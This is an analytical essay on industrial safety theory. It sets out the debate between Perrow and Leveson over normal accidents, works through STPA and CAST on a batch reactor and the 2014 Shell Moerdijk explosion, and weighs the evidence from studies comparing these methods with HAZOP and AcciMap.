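Complex, tightly coupled systems also present a management dilemma. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, but complexity requires local decisions, because only operators close to the process can make sense of unexpected interactions. Perrow saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he wanted society to abandon it, scale it back sharply, or make it more linear and loosely coupled.

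### Testing the case against inevitability

Leveson and colleagues agree that complexity makes design errors more likely and emergencies harder to manage, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in particular industries. They argue that if he were right, the industries he classified as complex and tightly coupled should have the highest accident rates. Yet no nuclear weapon had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft had a very low accident rate. Oil refineries and chemical plants had high rates, although Perrow rated manufacturing as linear and loosely coupled.

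The chemical plants are a poor counterexample, because Perrow's chart places them close to nuclear plants and separate from manufacturing. The other cases are stronger but still indirect. Perrow's claim concerns accidents caused by unexpected combinations of failures, which he considers much rarer than ordinary component failure accidents, so an industry's overall accident rate is weak evidence about them.

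A good record so far does not disprove inevitability either. If accidental nuclear detonations happened at random, at an average rate of one per century, the chance of having none in 60 years would be e^(−0.6), or about 55%. But the same reasoning exposes a weakness in Perrow's position, because any accident with a constant probability above zero becomes almost certain over a long enough time. People deciding whether to build a nuclear plant need to know how often to expect an accident and how bad it would be, and the chart gives neither figure.

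The accident records that the chart was meant to explain may also have influenced it. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow acknowledges that he may have inferred complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often system accidents occurred. If air traffic control had few of them, he might have assumed that it was not very complex or tightly coupled and then looked for evidence. He writes that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" and proposes testing the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts. He later cited Wolf and Berniker's study of the petroleum industry as one such test and reported that it supported the theory.

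Leveson and colleagues would classify systems by their design features instead of by industry. They argue that coupling is largely a design choice. Air traffic control is safe, in their view, because its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the interactions between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Nuclear plants can also differ in design, although the United States had mandated one basic design.

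This is a good objection to putting a whole industry at one point on a chart, but Perrow had already accepted much of it. In his encyclopedia entry, he describes how separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control, and says that most systems that were once complex and tightly coupled have become less so. He also recommended decoupling nuclear plants from their stores of spent fuel. The remaining disagreement is about how far designers can simplify and decouple systems without unacceptable sacrifices. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of efficiency or functionality. They consider how much risk to accept a partly moral and political choice. Perrow thought existing nuclear plants could not be decoupled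 enough and should be abandoned.

Both sides distrust redundancy. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt. They accuse Perrow of treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity, or use connectors that fit together only in the right way. Some measures, such as lifeboats, work even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident. These examples weaken the claim that every safety measure adds complexity, but they don't show that engineers can remove every dangerous interaction from a system that has to remain complex.

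The final objection is that accidents can happen without any failure, as the Mars Polar Lander showed. This dispute is partly about what "failure" means. Leveson counts a failure only when a component does not meet its specification, whereas Perrow includes faulty designs and procedures among the things that can fail. By his definition, the lander's design had failed. The accident would still fit his theory poorly, because his system accidents require several failures to interact, and a single design error was enough to cause this one.

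In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) restated his theory without addressing the 2009 critique. He reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe but unexpected interactions still bring the system down. He blamed both Chernobyl and Fukushima on management failures, so neither qualified. This definition protects the theory from many counterexamples, but it also means the theory covers fewer real accidents. In 1984, Perrow had anticipated a major nuclear disaster, and two followed, but neither happened in the way his theory describes.

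The sociologist John Downer accepts the narrow scope and defends the theory on those terms. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) argues that the small faults behind a normal accident look no different beforehand from countless harmless ones, so investigators can recognise them as warnings only in hindsight. If he is right, better feedback would not always help, because a controller could receive every relevant signal and have no reason to act. Leveson and colleagues could reply that an engineer can sometimes block a whole class of accidents without foreseeing each combination of faults.

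Downer describes a second kind of unavoidable accident, the "epistemic accident". In 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading, and had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers believed no crack could grow from an undetectable size to that length between inspections, but many tiny cracks along a line of rivets had suddenly joined into one.

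Downer considers the engineers' belief reasonable because it rested on extensive laboratory work and decades of experience. The case is open to dispute, because the official investigation also criticised the airline's maintenance, and the airline rejected that criticism. If Downer is right, the accident also shows a limit of STAMP. Its classification includes a wrong model of the aircraft, but that would not have helped engineers find the error while the available evidence supported their model.

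## STPA and CAST: how they work and how they have been tested

Engineers apply STAMP mainly through two methods. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find hazards before an accident, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to analyse an accident that has already happened. In both, the analyst draws the safety control structure and looks for ways a controller could violate, or did violate, a safety constraint. Neither method produces a probability.

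### STPA on the batch reactor

John Thomas, an MIT engineer who works with Leveson, teaches STPA with the batch reactor that Kletz described. For the first step, his *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists two losses: deaths from exposure to toxic chemicals, and economic loss. The matching hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the plant's product. Designers can control a hazard more fully than a loss. They can keep a chemical inside the plant, but they can't control the wind or who is standing outside. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, which also works through the reactor example, narrows the hazard to catalyst in the reactor without water flowing through the condenser.

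The second step is to draw the control structure. Here, the drawing shows that the operator can start and stop the process, and that the computer can open and close the water and catalyst valves and receives information about the state of the plant. The drawing contains far less detail than an engineering diagram, so a team can begin the analysis while the design is still a concept.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks when it could lead to the hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too short or too long a time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture slides from 2016, lists ten unsafe control actions for the reactor's computer:

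| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | When the catalyst valve is open | | More than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens | Stops before the valve is fully open |
| Close water valve | | While the catalyst valve is open | Before the catalyst valve closes | |
| Open catalyst valve | | When the water valve is not open | More than X seconds before the water valve opens | |
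| Close catalyst valve | When the water valve is closed | | More than X seconds after the water valve closes | Stops before the valve is fully closed |

X is a time that someone who knows the chemistry has to supply. The empty cells apply only to the hazard of a toxic release. For example, closing the catalyst valve cannot cause a release, but it could cause the other hazard by stopping production. The analyst therefore has to label each entry with its hazard or make a separate table for each hazard.

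The accident Kletz described fits the last column because the oil alarm interrupted the increase in cooling water. A team working through the table would have had to consider an interrupted water command, whatever had interrupted it.

The analyst then rewrites each entry as a safety constraint. "Computer opens catalyst valve when water valve not open" becomes a rule that the computer must not do so.

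The fourth step is to find scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. The computer might open the catalyst valve without water because nobody told the programmer that the order mattered. It might also have a wrong process model, registering the water valve as open because it had sent the command when the valve had stuck. The analyst also looks for cases in which the computer gives the right command but no water flows, perhaps because the supply has run dry. These scenarios need different remedies. A flow meter would reveal a stuck valve or a dry pipe, but would not correct a program with the wrong sequence.

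Together, the constraints require the water valve to open before the catalyst valve and close after it. If the reactor's computer had followed this rule, the cooling water would already have been flowing when the alarm froze the controls. Engineers would still have had to check that the flow was large enough for the reaction. The example demonstrates the method but does not test it, because the analysts already knew how the accident had happened.

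### CAST on the Moerdijk explosion

On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, while operators were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst. Burning catalyst pellets hit two people, and debris landed as far as 800 metres away. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* starts with the equipment and works up the control structure. For each controller, she identifies its responsibilities and unsafe actions, then looks for the beliefs and circumstances that made those actions seem reasonable at the time.

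The operators were warming the unit by circulating liquid ethylbenzene over the catalyst pellets. There was too little nitrogen to spread the liquid properly, and the ethylbenzene flow was unsteady, so some pellets stayed dry. Ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, and the dry zones had too little liquid to carry the heat away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the resulting hot spots, and the reactions began to produce gas.

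Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. A protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, because liquid in the flare would have been dangerous. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 bar within about two minutes, much faster than the relief valves could handle.

Leveson concludes that no physical control failed until the vessels burst, but her account leaves some doubt. The safety controller had reset itself after an earlier high-level alarm that evening. It did not reset after the second alarm, for reasons the official investigators could not explain, so the outlet stayed closed. She suggests examining the software closely. Even if there was a fault, the design was dangerous, because a device that kept liquid out of the flare could also block the release of gas.

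The operators made several decisions that look bad in hindsight. They began heating after about 45 minutes of circulation, added more heat when the temperature seemed to be rising too slowly, and did not respond to alarms. They were experienced in normal production, but the panel operator and the team leader had never restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which happened only every three or four years. Alarms and unstable flows had been common in previous restarts, so the operators considered them normal. Their screens showed the temperature but not how fast it was rising. The design data called for heating at 30°C per hour, but the work instructions omitted this limit, and the operators agreed with a process engineer on 50°C per hour. The automatic control system could have managed the heating rate, but its designers had configured it only for normal production.

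In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) treats this as a typical problem for people who supervise automation. She predicts that introducing AI into process control will make such problems worse, but she does not analyse an AI system.

Everyone involved, including the plant's designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests in 1977 had supported this belief, but for a catalyst with a different composition. Leveson traces how the evidence became outdated:

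- In 1999 and 2000, Shell tested a new catalyst, but not under start-up conditions.
- In 2010, a reactor of the same design at a Shell plant in Nanhai, China, overheated by hundreds of degrees during start-up. Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak.
- In 2011, the manufacturer changed its production process, and the catalyst then contained considerably more hexavalent chromium compounds.
- In 2014, staff at Moerdijk assumed in a risk screening that the catalyst had the same properties as before, and did no laboratory tests.

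Shell had a procedure for assessing the risks of such changes, but managers did not make sure people followed it. They also let operators write the restart instructions. The operators relied largely on the 2011 instructions, which came from 2007. The original design book contained the missing limits, but the operators found it too detailed to understand. Managers were reassured by a fall in the number of leaks, their main indicator of safety, but they could not have learned about a change in the catalyst from that number.

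At the top of the structure, Dutch regulators relied on companies to find their own shortcomings, partly because the regulators' resources were limited. According to Leveson, in their annual inspections they checked that a company had the right written procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them. They did not notice, or did not act on, Shell's departures from its own safety management system.

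The analysis illustrates CAST well, but it is weak evidence that CAST finds causes that other methods miss. Leveson took her facts from the Dutch Safety Board's report, which she praises for looking beyond failures, and had to guess at much of Shell's internal organisation. Her main addition is a long list of unanswered questions, such as who assigned inexperienced operators to the restart and why nobody enforced the procedure for changes. Investigators who used CAST from the beginning could have asked the people involved.

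### Comparisons with older methods

In her 2011 book, Leveson wrote that her approach had so far proved more effective, less expensive and easier to use than existing techniques. Much of the early evidence came from people who had developed or taught it. Thomas lists eight comparisons and gives results for seven, all favourable to STPA. In one, an MIT master's student found 175 causes of accidents with a blood gas analyser, while an existing failure modes and effects analysis contained 75. The student's analysis included nine scenarios that had led to a serious product recall, which is stronger evidence than the number of causes, since a longer list may include trivial or overlapping ones. In another comparison, the Electric Power Research Institute ran a blind study of cooling systems for nuclear reactors, and only STPA identified the scenario behind a real accident.

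Leveson is more cautious about the process industry, where HAZOP is common and scientific comparisons with STPA "are only beginning". She complains that many published comparisons match HAZOP experts against STPA beginners, or use very simple systems. She thinks the best available study is by Jamal and colleagues (2022), who compared the methods on a carbon dioxide removal system at a real fertilizer plant.

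A qualified HAZOP team analysed the system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions, mostly on matters such as interlocks, alarms and procedures. After the plant began operating, it had a hydrogen fire, partly because a valve supplying seal gas did not close when another unit, the methanator, shut down. The HAZOP team had not identified the need for the valve to close. A team of STPA experts then analysed the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the plant's staff had worked out afterwards.

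The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew less about the plant. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP team was worse at finding unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback, conflicting commands from several controllers, and operators' false assumptions about what the automation would do. According to Leveson's theory, an analysis based on failures and deviations will tend to miss these kinds of problems.

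This is a stronger test than the reactor or Moerdijk examples, because the STPA team had to find a cause it did not know about. But it covers only one plant, and the comparison could hardly have favoured HAZOP, because HAZOP had already missed the problem. A fair estimate of how often each method succeeds would also need plants where HAZOP had prevented an accident, to see whether STPA would have prevented it too. Leveson reports HAZOP's 436 actions but gives no total for STPA, so readers cannot compare how many unnecessary recommendations the teams made.

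The authors may also have had an interest in the result. The reference in Leveson's article scrambles their names, but they appear to include John P. Thomas, her co-author on the method's main manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Such a connection would not invalidate a blind comparison, but it is a good reason to want a replication by people with no stake in either method.

### Whether analysts agree with each other

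A useful method should give similar results when different people apply it to the same case. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, tested this by comparing four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Two used Rasmussen and Svedung's AcciMap, and two used STAMP. The causes identified in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, compared with 38% for the two AcciMap analyses. The STAMP analysts also made recommendations for a wider range of levels in the system.

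This supports the idea that a more structured method makes analysts more consistent. But each method had only one pair of analyses, so the difference could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The figures also depend on how the researchers match and count causes. In an earlier version, Filho and colleagues (2017) reported overlaps of 61% and 31% for the same comparison. They also found that each analyst's focus and knowledge influenced the recommendations, an influence that a good method should limit.

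The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%, so an investigator's choice of method can greatly affect the result. Filho and colleagues treat this figure as a measure of validity, meaning whether a method identifies the right causes, but it cannot show which method is right. Two methods could agree and both be wrong, or disagree because each finds only some of the right causes.

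Adam Hulme, a human factors researcher in Australia, and his colleagues have run more formal tests. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, he, Stanton and others compared CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet, a newer method that represents an accident as a network. Agreement between analysts was significantly higher for CAST than for the other two, but only weak to moderate for all three. Analysts' consistency with their own earlier results showed no meaningful difference between the methods.

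The evidence for STPA is less favourable. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared it with two other systems-based methods. They measured whether analysts repeated their own results and whether those results matched a reference standard, using signal detection theory, which counts false alarms and misses as well as the genuine risks an analyst finds. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

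These results do not contradict the fertilizer study. In that study, the STPA practitioners, each with more than a decade of experience, found one important cause. Hulme and colleagues measured how closely a whole list of risks matches a standard and how well an analyst can reproduce it. A company could benefit from STPA even if another team would have produced a somewhat different list, but it should not assume that a single analysis is complete. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues separately tested the validity of CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet and concluded that more research was needed before people could use such methods with confidence.

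### Risk without probability

Safety engineers usually define risk by combining the probability of a harmful event with its severity. In STAMP, Leveson defines it by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. An analyst assessing risk at a chemical plant would therefore look for flaws in the control structure, such as missing feedback or weak supervision, rather than calculate the probability of an explosion.

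Risk analysts such as Terje Aven, a Norwegian researcher, object that decisions still require some treatment of uncertainty. An STPA team may identify hundreds of scenarios, and a company cannot address them all at once. If it can afford a second flow meter or better restart training, but not both, its managers need some idea of how likely each problem is and how much each measure would help. Judging the strength of a control also involves likelihood, since a strong control is one that will probably work when people need it.

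Leveson argues against relying on probabilities because they are least trustworthy where they matter most. In 1997, analysts at Moerdijk left an ethylbenzene explosion out of their quantitative risk analysis. They knew the consequences would be enormous but considered the event highly unlikely. Their estimate rested on the belief that ethylbenzene and the catalyst did not react, and nobody tested that belief again when the catalyst changed. Leveson argues that accidents happen precisely when the assumptions behind a design and its safety analysis are wrong, and a risk calculated from those assumptions will then look reassuringly low.

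Her alternative is to record the assumptions during the hazard analysis and watch for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, a change in the catalyst's composition would have been such a sign and could have prompted a new test. Rasmussen had similarly suggested using the assumptions of a risk analysis as specifications for running a plant.

This counters the use of a single number as proof of safety, but analysts still have to deal with uncertainty. An analyst who took uncertainty seriously would also have objected to the 1997 estimate, because its main support was a 20-year-old test that did not cover later changes in the catalyst. Someone also has to decide which of a plant's many assumptions are doubtful and important enough to monitor. STPA can help identify those assumptions and how they could lead to a loss, but managers still need at least a rough judgement of likelihood to decide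 which to deal with first.
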